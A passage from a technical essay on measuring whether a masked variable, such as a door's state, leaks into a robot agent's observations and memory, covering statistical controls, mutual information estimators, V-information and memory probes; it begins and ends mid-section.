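The designer should hold out data that matches the claim. If the robot will always work in one building, new episodes in that building are a fair test. Claims about new buildings require data from buildings not used to develop the decoder, and claims about newly generated simulator worlds require new seeds. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) applies the same rule to the smaller splits used to choose a decoder's settings. It also reserves the test data for the final score, since a designer who keeps adjusting the decoder after seeing that score is fitting it to the test.

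### Counting episodes instead of frames

Suppose the designer records 50 episodes of 200 frames each, and the door never changes during an episode. The log has 10,000 frames but only 50 independent values of M.

This makes chance matches likely. The observations might contain 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features that are constant within each episode, such as whether a particular box is in view. Each would match the door in about 25 of the 50 episodes on average, but the best would probably match in 36 or more. A decoder could learn that feature and be right in 72% of its training episodes without any leakage.

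The small number of episodes also widens the error bars on the test. Say the designer divides the episodes into five groups and tests each group with a decoder trained on the other four, so that every episode serves once as test data. The decoders are right on 60% of all frames, for a door that is open half the time. If the 10,000 results were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) = 0.0049

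and the 95% interval would run from 59.0% to 61.0%, apparently conclusive evidence of a leak. But a decoder that is wrong on one frame is often wrong on the next 199. The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts built from shared templates:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of frames, m is the number per episode, and ρ is the correlation between results within an episode. For this example:

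| Correlation within an episode (ρ) | Effective sample size | 95% interval for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 59.0% to 61.0% |
| 0.1 | 478 | 55.6% to 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50.4% to 69.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 46.4% to 73.6% |

In the last row, the decoder is either right or wrong for a whole episode, and the interval is 14 times as wide as in the first row. It includes 50%, so the result is compatible with no leakage, but also with 73.6% accuracy, which would imply at least 0.17 bits of leakage.

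The designer can calculate the standard error without guessing ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for clustered standard errors that adds up how much results in the same group vary together. If the episodes are of equal length, the designer can instead simply calculate the accuracy for each episode and divide the standard deviation of those 50 accuracies by √50.

Longer episodes would help little when ρ is high. Splitting the same 10,000 frames among 1,000 episodes of ten frames would narrow the worst-case interval to between 57% and 63%. However, ten frames may be too few for the cues to build up, so episodes should still be as long as the memory the designer assumes the agent has.

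### Shuffled and planted controls

A shuffled control shows what result to expect without leakage. The designer keeps each episode's observations but pairs them with the M values from another episode, then retrains the decoder from scratch and tests it again. After 99 shuffles, the designer compares the real result with the shuffled ones. Without leakage, the probability that the real result beats all 99 is 1%. Bias can push mutual information estimates above zero bits even on shuffled data, so this baseline matters for bits as well as accuracy.

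The swaps have to preserve whatever the designer lets the agent know. If the robot may use a clock and the door is usually open on the day shift, the test should swap values only between episodes from the same shift. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011), a paper on recordings from nerve cells, points out that shuffling trials also tests whether the trials are independent and statistically alike. If the camera's lens gets dirtier over the same weeks that staff start using the door more often, the test may detect that shared drift.

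Shuffling single frames gives a false baseline. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. They measured dependence with distance correlation, which is zero for independent variables and at most one. After 5,000 steps, it averaged 0.500 for the walks and 0.025 for the individual steps. They also prove that, as such walks get longer, the probability of a false positive from a test based on shuffling single time points approaches one. A robot's drifting position estimate behaves much like one of these walks.

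If M changes often within an episode, the designer can shift it in time instead. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) compares the association at the true alignment with the association after sliding one series up to 19 steps either way. The test reports a link only if the association is stronger at the true alignment than at all 38 others. Harris simulated two-valued series that tended to keep their value from step to step. A standard test that didn't account for this usually found a link between unrelated series, while the shift test did so in 10 of 1,000 simulations. When the series were linked, the shift test detected the link in 869 of 1,000. The test's guarantee holds only if the statistical behaviour of the shifted series stays the same over time, so it doesn't cover a door that always opens at step 100.

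A planted control checks for the opposite error, a test too weak to find a real leak. The designer adds an artificial input to a copy of the log, such as a bit that agrees with M in 60% of episodes and so carries 0.029 bits of information about M. If the decoder misses this input, its failure to find other leaks of that size is weak evidence that there are none. The bit should keep one value for the whole episode. If the designer drew a new value in each of 200 frames, even a bit that matched M only 56% of the time would let a majority vote identify M about 96% of the time. A second planted input could split the information between two distant frames, like the staircase switches, to check that the decoder can combine them.

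The planted bit also shows how much data a strict limit requires. With 50 test episodes, a decoder that reads the 60% bit perfectly would beat chance at the 5% significance level only about one time in three. A planted bit that leaks 0.01 bits agrees with M 56% of the time, so a designer who sets the limit there would need about 430 test episodes for an 80% chance of detecting it.

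## Estimating mutual information with the masked variable

Every method of estimating mutual information, in bits, from a log's samples has its own errors. Some methods detect leakage where there is none, while others miss real leakage.

Much of the software for this job uses natural logarithms and reports its results in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits.

### Counting in bins

The most direct method is to count. The designer divides the range of each feature into bins, counts how often each bin occurs with each value of M, and treats the resulting fractions, p̂, as probabilities:

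Î(M; O) = Σ p̂(m, o) log₂ [p̂(m, o) / (p̂(m) p̂(o))]

Chance differences between these fractions and the true probabilities tend to push the estimate up. Suppose a feature with 100 bins has nothing to do with a door that is open half the time. With 1,000 samples, each bin holds about ten. In about a third of such bins, chance alone produces a split of seven to three or worse, and the formula treats every uneven split as information about the door. For independent variables with a and b bins and N samples, the false leakage averages about

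(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

In this case a is 2 and b is 100, so the false leakage is 0.071 bits, more than twice what a real cue with 60% accuracy carries. N counts independent samples, so the earlier log of 50 episodes has an N of only 50. With that N, even ten bins would produce about 0.13 bits of false leakage.

The designer can subtract either the expected bias or the average estimate from shuffled data. Another correction relies on the bias being proportional to 1/N. With half the data, the false leakage in the example doubles to 0.143 bits, so doubling the full-data estimate and subtracting the half-data estimate cancels the bias. None of these corrections is exact when many bins are nearly empty.

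Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide a real leak. Merging bins is a computation on the observations, so it can lose information but never add any. For example, a faint change in brightness disappears if both brightness levels fall into the same bin. Adding features increases the bias, because six features with ten bins each make a million combinations.

*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) compared estimators on 40 tasks with known mutual information. The histogram methods worked in low dimensions but weren't viable once the two variables had four or more dimensions combined. Counting therefore suits a masked variable with few values and one or two simple features, such as an error code or the step number.

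### Measuring distances between samples

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, replaced fixed bins with distances between neighbouring samples. Suppose M is a door's hinge angle and O is the brightness of the floor. The distance between two samples is either their difference in angle or their difference in brightness, whichever is larger. For each sample, the method finds the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. It then counts how many samples are closer than that in angle alone, nₘ, and how many are closer in brightness alone, nₒ. The estimate in nats is

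Î(M; O) = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nₘ + 1) + ψ(nₒ + 1)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If brightness depends on the angle, samples with similar angles have similar brightness. A sample's nearest neighbour is then close, so few other samples fall within that distance on either variable, and these small counts make the estimate large.

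The method's main advantage over counting is that its estimates appear to average zero when nothing leaks. Kraskov and colleagues found this in simulations of independent variables for every distribution they tried, but they had no proof that it always holds.

The formula assumes that both variables are continuous. A door that is only open or closed produces many ties, so the designer needs a version for discrete values. Continuous variables can also cause trouble. If a simulator without noise keeps an exact function of the hinge angle in the observations, the true mutual information is infinite, and the estimate mostly reflects the sample size and rounding. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that a correlation of 0.999999 already corresponds to 6.56 nats (9.5 bits), so a rounding error in the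 sixth decimal place can change the answer greatly. Grouping the angle into ranges that matter for the mask avoids this problem.

Irrelevant features are a more common problem. Czyż and colleagues created pairs of multidimensional variables in which only two components of one were related to two of the other, and the rest were noise. With 10,000 samples and five components per variable, the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 70% of the true mutual information, but with 25 components per variable it was about 10%. The noise dominated the distances between samples, so those with similar values of the related components no longer counted as neighbours. A robot's log usually resembles the 25-component case, with a few features that leak the masked variable among many that don't.

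Rescaling a feature, such as by changing its units, leaves the mutual information unchanged but changes which samples are neighbours, so the estimate can change. Czyż and colleagues standardised every feature to the same mean and spread before estimating.

### Using a decoder's held-out loss

A decoder avoids the need to measure distances. It takes the observations and outputs a probability for each value of M. Its cross-entropy loss on one test sample is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. For example, a decoder that gave the true state of the door a probability of 0.5 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 0.9 loses 0.152 bits. With q(m | o) as the decoder's probability, the estimate is

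I(M; O) ≥ H(M) − average of [−log₂ q(m | o)]

If the door is open half the time and the average loss is 0.55 bits, the observations carry at least 0.45 bits of information about the door. If the loss is instead 0.55 nats, which is 0.79 bits, the lower bound is only 0.21 bits.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is a lower bound. The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the decoder's probabilities and the correct ones, which is never negative. A better decoder narrows the gap, but no decoder can have a true average loss below the real uncertainty. The guarantee covers only held-out episodes, because a decoder can memorise its training data.

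A decoder's loss can establish more leakage than its accuracy does. For the earlier cue, which is certain 20% of the time and otherwise blank, a decoder's 60% accuracy establishes only 0.029 bits. But a good decoder has a loss of 0 bits when the cue appears and 1 bit when it doesn't, so its average loss of 0.8 bits establishes the full 0.2 bits of leakage.

When this method fails, the decoder is usually overconfident. Suppose a decoder is right 90% of the time but always gives its guess a probability of 99.9%. Each mistake then adds almost 10 bits to the total loss, so the average loss is 0.998 bits and the estimate is 0.002 bits. If the same decoder gave its guesses a probability of 90%, the estimate would be 0.531 bits. The designer can correct overconfidence by using a separate set of episodes to rescale the probabilities before the final test.

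The formula also needs H(M). If the simulator sets the door by a fair coin toss, H(M) is exactly 1 bit. If the designer estimates both terms from data, the result is no longer a strict lower bound. For a door the extra error is usually small, but for a continuous M the entropy may be very hard to estimate. Poole and colleagues note that the designer can still compare losses to see which of two features carries more information, because H(M) is the same for both.

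### Comparing real pairs with mismatched ones

Two other neural methods don't require the entropy of M. Both use a network, called a critic, that scores how well a value of M fits an observation.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the method known as MINE. It uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan, in which T is the critic's score:

I(M; O) ≥ E_real[T(M, O)] − ln E_mismatched[exp T(M, O)]

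The first average covers real pairs from the log. For the second, the designer shuffles the values of M so that they no longer match their observations. Training raises the scores of real pairs relative to mismatched ones.

The light cue that agrees with the door 90% of the time shows what the best critic computes. A real pair agrees with probability 0.9 and a mismatched pair with probability 0.5, so agreement is 1.8 times as common among real pairs. Disagreement is 0.2 times as common. The best scores are the logarithms of these ratios, which are 0.848 and −2.322 in bits. The average over real pairs is

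0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.531 bits

The average ratio over mismatched pairs is (1.8 + 0.2) / 2, which is 1. Its logarithm is zero, so the method gives exactly the right answer.

With real data, the second average is hard to estimate because a few rare pairs with very high scores can dominate it, and a finite sample may contain none of them. Poole and colleagues show that the formula computed from samples is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. The decoder's loss with a known H(M) is therefore a better choice for a designer who wants a strict lower bound.

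Lambrechts and colleagues used MINE to compare agents' memories with the correct belief. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies MINE to robot manipulation and shuffles samples within each training batch. With this kind of shuffling, if a door stays open or closed for a whole episode, the designer should fill each batch from many episodes. Otherwise the "mismatched" pairs might all have the correct door state, and the estimate would be close to zero.

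The second method, InfoNCE, turns estimation into a matching test. It takes a batch of K real pairs, and for each observation the critic has to identify which of the K values of M belongs to it. With f as the critic's score:

I(M; O) ≥ average of ln { exp f(mᵢ, oᵢ) / [(1/K) Σⱼ exp f(mⱼ, oᵢ)] }

The critic picks one option out of K, so even if it always picks correctly, the estimate can't exceed log₂ K, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. The cap doesn't matter for a door's state, which has at most 1 bit, or for a parcel's position on one of 64 shelves, which has at most 6. But a robot's position to the nearest centimetre in a room 10 metres square has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and measuring that much information would require a batch of about a million.

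Poole and colleagues prove that InfoNCE is, on average, a lower bound on mutual information, and find that its estimates vary less between samples than those from methods like MINE. They also describe a compromise that raises the cap on the estimate to log₂(K/α), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.01 raises the cap by 6.6 bits but makes the estimates vary more.

### How much a sample can guarantee

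The cap on InfoNCE comes from its formula, but a related limit applies to every method. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any procedure that turns N samples into a lower bound and is correct with 99% probability whatever the true distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, its result is at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

with at least 96% probability. For 1,000 samples this is 18.8 nats, or 27 bits.

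The proof relies on how little a sample reveals about rare possibilities. Suppose a designer masks a building's floor plan and collects data in 1,000 buildings, each with a different plan. The plans could be unlimited in variety, or they could come from a pool of about 100 million. A thousand draws from a pool that large would almost never include the same plan twice, so the designer can't tell the two cases apart. A procedure that is safe in every case has to allow for the smaller pool, which has less than 27 bits of entropy. Guaranteeing 100 bits in this way would require about 90 trillion samples.

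The theorem contradicted a result by Belghazi and colleagues that a moderate number of samples is enough for an accurate estimate. McAllester and Stratos traced the contradiction to an error in the earlier proof.

The limit applies only to procedures that assume nothing about the distribution. A designer who generates M in a simulator knows H(M) and can use the decoder's loss to demonstrate a much larger leak. If the simulator draws 100 independent coin tosses per episode and a decoder predicts nearly all of them in new episodes, the leak must be close to 100 bits.

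Small leaks are also easy to miss when they depend on rare events. In the earlier storeroom example, the light shows in only 0.5% of episodes, so a log of 200 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none with the light on. Every estimator would then give a leakage of zero. The designer can avoid this by placing a person in the storeroom in half the episodes, estimating how often the light shows for each value of M, and then calculating the leakage with the room's natural occupancy rate of 1%.

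### How the methods perform on images

Foresti and colleagues tested estimators on pairs of images that shared only information about their class, such as which digit they showed. With ten equally common classes, the true mutual information was 3.32 bits. One test used raw images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. Another used photographs that a separate network had first compressed to 16 numbers each. The errors, converted from nats, were:

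| Method | Error on raw digit images (bits) | Error on compressed photographs (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (Kraskov and colleagues) | Too slow to finish | 0.00 |
| A second nearest-neighbour method, WKL | Too slow to finish | 3.32 |
| MINE | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| MINE with a looser formula, NWJ | 1.96 | 0.03 |
| InfoNCE | Too slow to finish | 0.01 |
| MINDE-C | 0.74 | 0.17 |

In every test on the photographs, WKL's error equalled the true mutual information, as it would if WKL had always returned zero, so a designer who used it alone would have approved a mask that leaked everything.

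The two tests used different images, so compression may not explain all of the difference between the columns. But the neural methods also failed on the raw photographs. Foresti and colleagues conclude that compressing the data first helps even neural estimators, which might seem able to find the relevant features on their own, and that no method is best in every setting.

Compression can remove the information that a leakage test is meant to measure. The network in this experiment kept the information about class that the images shared, but a network trained to recognise furniture might discard a faint change in the light on a wall, and every estimate from its output would then be too low. The designer can instead train the compressing network to predict M, which makes it the first part of a decoder.

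MINDE-C, the last method in the table, belongs to a newer group that trains a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. These methods work best when the mutual information is very large. *InfoBridge* (2025) tested a related method on strongly dependent variables with 20 to 160 dimensions. That method's estimates were closest to the true values, while MINE and InfoNCE underestimated the high ones. But this test used 100,000 training samples, and Foresti and colleagues found that diffusion methods perform worse than the others on small samples, where they tend to overestimate. A designer with only a few hundred episodes could therefore measure leakage that isn't there.

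*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) finds that neural estimates from small samples can be reliable when a few hidden quantities account for the whole dependence, even if the data have many dimensions. In one test, 256 samples were enough for variables with 500 dimensions. A door meets this condition in principle, because everything an observation reveals about it can be summarized by one number, the probability that it is open, though the network still has to learn how to compute that number.

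Abdelaleem and colleagues also recommend checks that most estimators lack. They stop training before the critic starts to memorise the data, repeat the estimate on smaller subsets to see whether it drifts with sample size, and report a confidence interval. A simple linear method gives another check, because if its estimate is higher than the neural network's, the network has missed some of the information.

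### What a low estimate leaves open

The decoder's loss and InfoNCE both give lower bounds on the mutual information. A high value on new data can prove leakage, but a low value doesn't rule it out, because a better decoder might get a higher value from the same data.

In the hidden-object experiments by Behari and colleagues, a fully connected network classified object size with 53.6% accuracy, while the best convolutional network reached 94.7% on the same measurements. If the two sizes were equally common, the first result implies at least 0.004 bits of information about size, and the second at least 0.70 bits.

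The designer needs an upper bound on the mutual information to cap the leakage. Poole and colleagues give one, but it requires the probability of each observation for each value of M. A designer may know these probabilities for a simple simulated sensor with added noise, but for a camera image they depend on everything else in the scene and are rarely practical to calculate.

Most test reports should therefore state what the designer tried, so that someone else can check it. For example, a designer could report that three kinds of decoder, trained on 5,000 episodes, found no leakage, and that all of them found a planted leak of 0.01 bits. A low estimate doesn't support the much stronger claim that the mask leaks less than 0.01 bits.

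### Converting published accuracies to bits

Papers on hidden objects usually report accuracy, which Fano's inequality converts to a minimum leakage. The earlier floor of 1.2 bits for the blank-wall camera, which counted people with 94.4% accuracy, shows the steps. With three equally common classes, H(M) is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The error rate is 0.056, and a wrong guess leaves two possibilities:

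I(M; O) ≥ 1.585 − H₂(0.056) − 0.056 × log₂ 2

= 1.585 − 0.311 − 0.056 = 1.218 bits

The same calculation puts other results from the earlier sections on one scale, if each had equally common classes:

| What the network identified | Accuracy | Minimum leakage (bits) | Maximum possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people, 17-second clips | 94.4% | 1.22 | 1.58 |
| Number of people, four-second clips | 79.4% | 0.65 | 1.58 |
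| Activity, 17-second clips | 93.7% | 1.86 | 2.32 |
| Target behind a block | 86.7% | 0.43 | 1 |
| Size of a hidden object | 94.7% | 0.70 | 1 |
| Shape of a hidden object | 38.8% | 0.97 | 4.91 |

The result for shape establishes more leakage than the result for size, even though its accuracy is only 38.8%. Guessing among 30 shapes would be right far less often.

The lower bound from Fano's inequality is conservative because it assumes that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. A table showing which classes the network confused can raise the bound. If the blank-wall network had always recognised an empty room and confused only one person with two, the same 94.4% accuracy would establish at least 1.31 bits of mutual information.

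Converting accuracy into a lower bound on mutual information requires the base rates. The linear classifier for blind agents identified collisions with 98% accuracy. This would give a lower bound of 0.86 bits if the agents had collided on half of all steps, but only 0.33 bits if they had collided on a tenth. The bound is also uncertain when the accuracy is uncertain. The blank-wall test covered only five new scenes, and if the true accuracy were 90%, its bound would fall to 1.02 bits.

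### Counting only usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a different target, called V-information. The designer first chooses V, the class of decoders to consider, such as all linear ones. V-information is the drop in loss that the best decoder in V can achieve by using the observations:

H_V(M | O) = lowest average of −log₂ f(m | o) for any decoder f in V

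I_V(O → M) = H_V(M) − H_V(M | O)

Here H_V(M) is the lowest loss that a decoder in V can reach without the observations. V-information equals mutual information if V includes every possible function, but it can be much smaller if V is restricted.

The staircase lamp shows the difference. It is on when its two switches are in different positions. Together the switches carry 1 bit about the lamp, but no weighted sum of their positions can separate "different" from "same". The V-information is therefore zero for linear decoders, but 1 bit for a small neural network. If the product of the two positions is added as a feature, a linear decoder can also recover the full bit.

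The multiplication made the existing information usable without adding any mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' main example, an encrypted message may have high mutual information with the sender's plans, but nobody without the key can use it. Decryption creates V-information, so the data processing inequality doesn't apply to this measure.

One argument for using V-information as the standard for masks is that it fits the question many designers are asking. If a small network will control the robot, an encrypted log of the door's state in the network's inputs is harmless in practice, but mutual information would count it as a complete leak. V-information also makes the decoder's held-out loss easier to interpret. The loss gives only a lower bound on mutual information that may be far below the true value, whereas to estimate V-information, the designer only has to come close to the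 best decoder in a stated class.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, if V isn't too complex. For confidence 1 − 2δ, one of the two terms in their error limit is

2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

B is the largest absolute value of the logarithm of a decoder's probability. If every decoder's probabilities lie between 1% and 99%, this term alone is 1.14 bits with 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, which is more than a door's entropy. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 13 million samples. For an actual test, an interval calculated from held-out episodes is more useful.

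The main objection is that the result depends on V, so a designer could choose a class so weak that any mask would pass. A V-information of zero for linear decoders also doesn't limit what a future agent with a larger network could infer, whereas true mutual information limits every agent. This matters most if the mask protects privacy, because the designer doesn't control who will analyse the records. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information.

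V-information is a reasonable standard for a mask that imitates a robot with fewer sensors, if V includes decoders at least as capable as any controller the robot will run. For privacy, mutual information should remain the target, even though the designer can usually establish only a lower bound on it. In both cases, the report should name the class of decoders, because a figure in bits isn't reproducible without it.

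### A complete test with a known answer

Before testing a real mask, the designer can try the whole procedure on a simulated proxy whose leakage is known. For example, a light that agrees with the door 75% of the time has a true leakage of 0.189 bits. The simulator sets the door by a coin toss in each of 1,000 episodes, so H(M) is 1 bit, and each episode has one reading of the light. In this example, the limit for the mask is 0.01 bits. The counts below are typical of such a simulation.

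**Estimate.** The designer trains a decoder on 600 episodes. The light agrees with the door in 456 of them, so the decoder learns to give a probability of 76% to the state that the light indicates. In the 400 test episodes, the light agrees 296 times, or 74% of the time. The decoder loses 0.396 bits when the light is right and 2.059 when it is wrong:

average loss = 0.74 × 0.396 + 0.26 × 2.059 = 0.828 bits

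estimated leakage = 1 − 0.828 = 0.172 bits

**Shuffled baseline.** The designer repeats the training and testing on 99 shuffled copies of the log. These copies contain no real link to learn, so their estimates average about −0.001 bits and rarely exceed 0.01. They can be negative because a decoder that has learned a chance pattern does slightly worse than one that always answers 50%. The estimate from the original log is higher than all 99 shuffled estimates.

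The loss has a standard deviation of 0.729 bits across the 400 test episodes, so the standard error is 0.729/√400 = 0.036 bits. The 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.24 bits and contains the true value of 0.189.

The lower end of the interval is ten times the limit, so the mask fails. The upper end shows how well this decoder might do on more data, but it doesn't cap the leakage, since a better decoder could exceed it. In this test there is nothing more to find, because the light has only two values, but with a camera image there might be.

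Counting how often the light agrees with the door provides a cross-check. They agree in 752 of the 1,000 episodes. If the two door states are equally common, and so are the two light readings, this gives an estimate of 0.192 bits, with an expected upward bias of 0.0007 bits. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their close agreement makes a mistake in the code less likely.

### Ranking the proxies

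A test on all the observations shows how much leaks but not where. To rank the proxies, the designer can train decoders on different sets of features and compare their losses. For features A and B:

I(M; B | A) ≈ loss with A alone − loss with A and B

The entropy H(M) cancels, so this works even when it is unknown. Other work on usable information defines conditional V-information in the same way, including *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses it to measure what one attribute of a data set adds once a model already has others.

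However, the difference is not a lower bound, because a poor first decoder can make B seem to add information that A already contained. The designer should train both decoders equally well and compare their losses episode by episode, which removes variation caused by some episodes being harder than others.

Suppose a robot has two cameras facing the same patch of light, which agrees with the door 90% of the time, and a microphone that gives an independent cue with 75% accuracy. The cameras always agree with each other. All three sensors together carry 0.601 bits:

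| Sensor | Information alone (bits) | Added to the first camera (bits) | Lost by deleting only this sensor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First camera | 0.531 | – | 0 |
| Second camera | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Microphone | 0.189 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

The cameras are the worst leaks when each sensor is measured alone. But the middle column, which measures the effect of deleting one sensor, shows zero for each camera because it is redundant while the other remains. The microphone therefore appears to be the only problem.

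The staircase switches show the reverse pattern, with zero bits in the first column and one bit in the last, so the ranking needs both measures.

Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since 20 features have more than a million combinations. The designer can reduce the work by grouping features that share a physical cause, such as everything that depends on the same light, and deleting each group. Deleting both cameras cuts the leakage from 0.601 bits to 0.189, and deleting the microphone as well brings it to zero.

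## Testing whether a trained agent recovers and uses the variable

A decoder trained on the delivery robot's log can show that the history reveals the door's state. But the robot's own network may not encode the cue, or may encode it without it ever affecting the robot's actions. The designer has to test the trained agent to find out.

### Available, stored and used information

Information about M is available if the history h contains it, and I(M; h) measures how much. The agent stores the information if it is also in the agent's memory z, the numbers its network carries from one step to the next. The agent uses the information if it would have acted differently had the information been different.

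The network computes its memory from the history. As long as the weights don't already encode M, the data processing inequality gives

I(M; z) ≤ I(M; h)

An agent therefore can't store more information than is available, but it can store far less, and some of what it stores may never affect its actions. It can also use information without storing it. For example, a robot with no memory that turns away from a dark floor is using the light in its current camera frame.

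A mask meant to protect privacy fails as soon as the information is available, even if the agent doesn't use it. Stored information matters if anyone copies the robot's memory to another machine. If the mask is meant to imitate a robot with fewer sensors, the designer mostly cares whether the agent uses the variable, although further training could teach the agent to act on information it already stores.

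### Probing the memory

To test storage, the designer freezes the agent's weights, runs the agent in new episodes, and records its memory z and the true value of M at every step. The designer then trains a probe to predict M from z. The probe's loss on held-out episodes gives a lower bound, in bits, on I(M; z).

Suppose the probe finds 0.40 bits about the door. The designer needs controls before concluding that the robot has learned to keep track of the door.

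One control is to shuffle the probe's labels, as in the leakage test. It is needed here because the memories are large. The blind navigation agents, whose collisions a linear probe identified, had 3,072 numbers in memory. Given one memory from each of 500 episodes, a linear probe with that many inputs can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. But its held-out score on shuffled labels should be close to zero bits. A clearly positive score points to a fault in the test, such as the same episode appearing in both the training and test data.

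The designer should also feed the same histories to an untrained network with the same structure and random weights, and probe its memory. A random recurrent network keeps traces of its recent inputs, which is why the agents with frozen networks could still control simulated bodies well. If the probe recovers 0.38 bits from the untrained network, training accounts for almost none of the 0.40 bits recovered from the trained one. That would mean the robot didn't need to learn anything about doors to store the information, but it still stores it, so any privacy leak remains.

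The memory usually also contains information about the current observation, so the probe may only be detecting the light currently in the camera's view. The designer can check by training a second probe on the current observation alone, or by probing the memory 20 steps after the light has left the camera's view.

The result also depends on the choice of probe. If an agent remembers the two staircase switches as separate numbers without combining them, only a nonlinear probe will find the lamp's state. If a linear probe succeeds on the trained agent but not on the untrained one, training has probably taught the agent to combine them.

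Some agents have no compact memory. A transformer, for example, may keep a window of raw observations, so everything in that window is trivially stored. For these agents, the designer can probe the layer just before the action instead.

### What recurrent Q-learners store

Lambrechts and colleagues measured how much their agents stored in memory throughout training. One task, the T-Maze, was a corridor ending in a junction, with treasure either up or down. The agent sees the treasure's direction only at the first step. It receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for a wrong turn or a bump into a wall. The agents used recurrent Q-learning, in which a network processes the history one step at a time and estimates the future reward of each action. The researchers trained networks with five types of memory cell, four times each, and periodically used MINE to estimate the mutual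 information between the memory and the correct belief.

In the 50-step maze without random movement, the history always determines where the agent is and where the treasure lies. There are 51 positions and two layouts, so the belief can single out any of 102 states:

log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits

The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. Position can account for at most log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits, so if the estimate is accurate, at least 0.83 bits must be about the treasure, out of a possible 1. In a 100-step maze, the best agents reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits. Position can account for up to 6.66 of these, so the same subtraction guarantees only 0.34 bits about the treasure.

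Here the return is stronger evidence than the bits, because an agent without information about the treasure's direction would turn the wrong way half the time. An agent that earns the maximum return must therefore have stored the direction until the junction and used it there.

The other main task, Mountain Hike, is harder to analyse. The agent crosses a hilly map and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude, so it has to infer its position from the way its altitude changes as it moves. In a variant, it also doesn't know which of four directions it is facing. Across all the tasks, agents with more information about the belief tended to get higher returns:

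| Task | Linear correlation of information and return | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50-step maze | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 100-step maze | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 50-step maze, 30% of moves random | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These figures pool measurements from different stages of training. Information and return both rise during training, so they would be correlated even if the information contributed nothing to the return. Stronger evidence that it does contribute is that no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return in either maze without random moves.

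This method compares the memory with the belief, not with M itself. Suppose a robot remembers a light cue that agrees with the door 90% of the time. Its belief that the door is open is then either 0.9 or 0.1, and its memory carries 1 bit about that belief but only 0.531 bits about the door. Information about the belief shows how faithfully the agent has processed its history. A designer who wants to measure leakage needs a probe that predicts M.

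Lambrechts and colleagues also added irrelevant variables, which drifted at random and affected neither the reward nor the rest of the world. The agents received noisy readings of these variables. Over training, the information about them in the agents' memory generally fell. In the maze, however, it didn't fall for agents with one type of memory cell, the BRC, even when there was only one irrelevant variable.

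Information about irrelevant variables can decline during training and still remain substantial. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, the GRU, a widely used type of recurrent cell, ended training with more information about them than about the variables it needed. A probe would have found plenty of stored information with no bearing on the best action. The amounts also kept changing long after the agent reached the optimal policy, so probing an early version doesn't show what a later version stores, even if the two behave identically.

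When the researchers replaced some or all of the GRU agents' actions with random ones, the stored information still rose over training, so it wasn't tied to one way of acting either. More randomness generally meant less information, though. A designer should probe the memory under several policies.

*Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear recurrent filter, a simple memory that only multiplies and adds, can reproduce the belief exactly, in logarithmic form, if the state changes deterministically. For example, a door might stay open or closed for a whole episode. Each reading that indicates an open door multiplies the odds of "open" by a fixed factor, which adds a fixed amount to the log odds, so a single running total holds everything the readings reveal about the door. A designer therefore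 can't rely on a simple memory to keep a masked variable hidden, although a trained agent may retain less than the proof shows is possible.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) suggests that a trained agent may store less than an ideal agent would. It treats the memory as the part of the belief on which the best action depends, and uses control theory to predict its structure. The predicted quantity, the co-state, describes how the future cost would change if the state shifted slightly. On a stabilisation task, most agents trained on reward alone showed no more of this structure than a linear decoder could extract from the state. Nearly all showed more when the training objective explicitly included it. An ideal agent's memory is therefore a poor guide to what a particular trained agent stores.

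### How well positions reveal a masked velocity

For a masked velocity, the designer can calculate what is available before probing anything. Suppose two position readings are 0.03 metres apart and 0.02 seconds pass between them:

0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5 m/s

Now let each reading have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.005 metres. The difference between two readings has an error √2 times as large, so the error in the speed is

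√2 × 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.35 m/s

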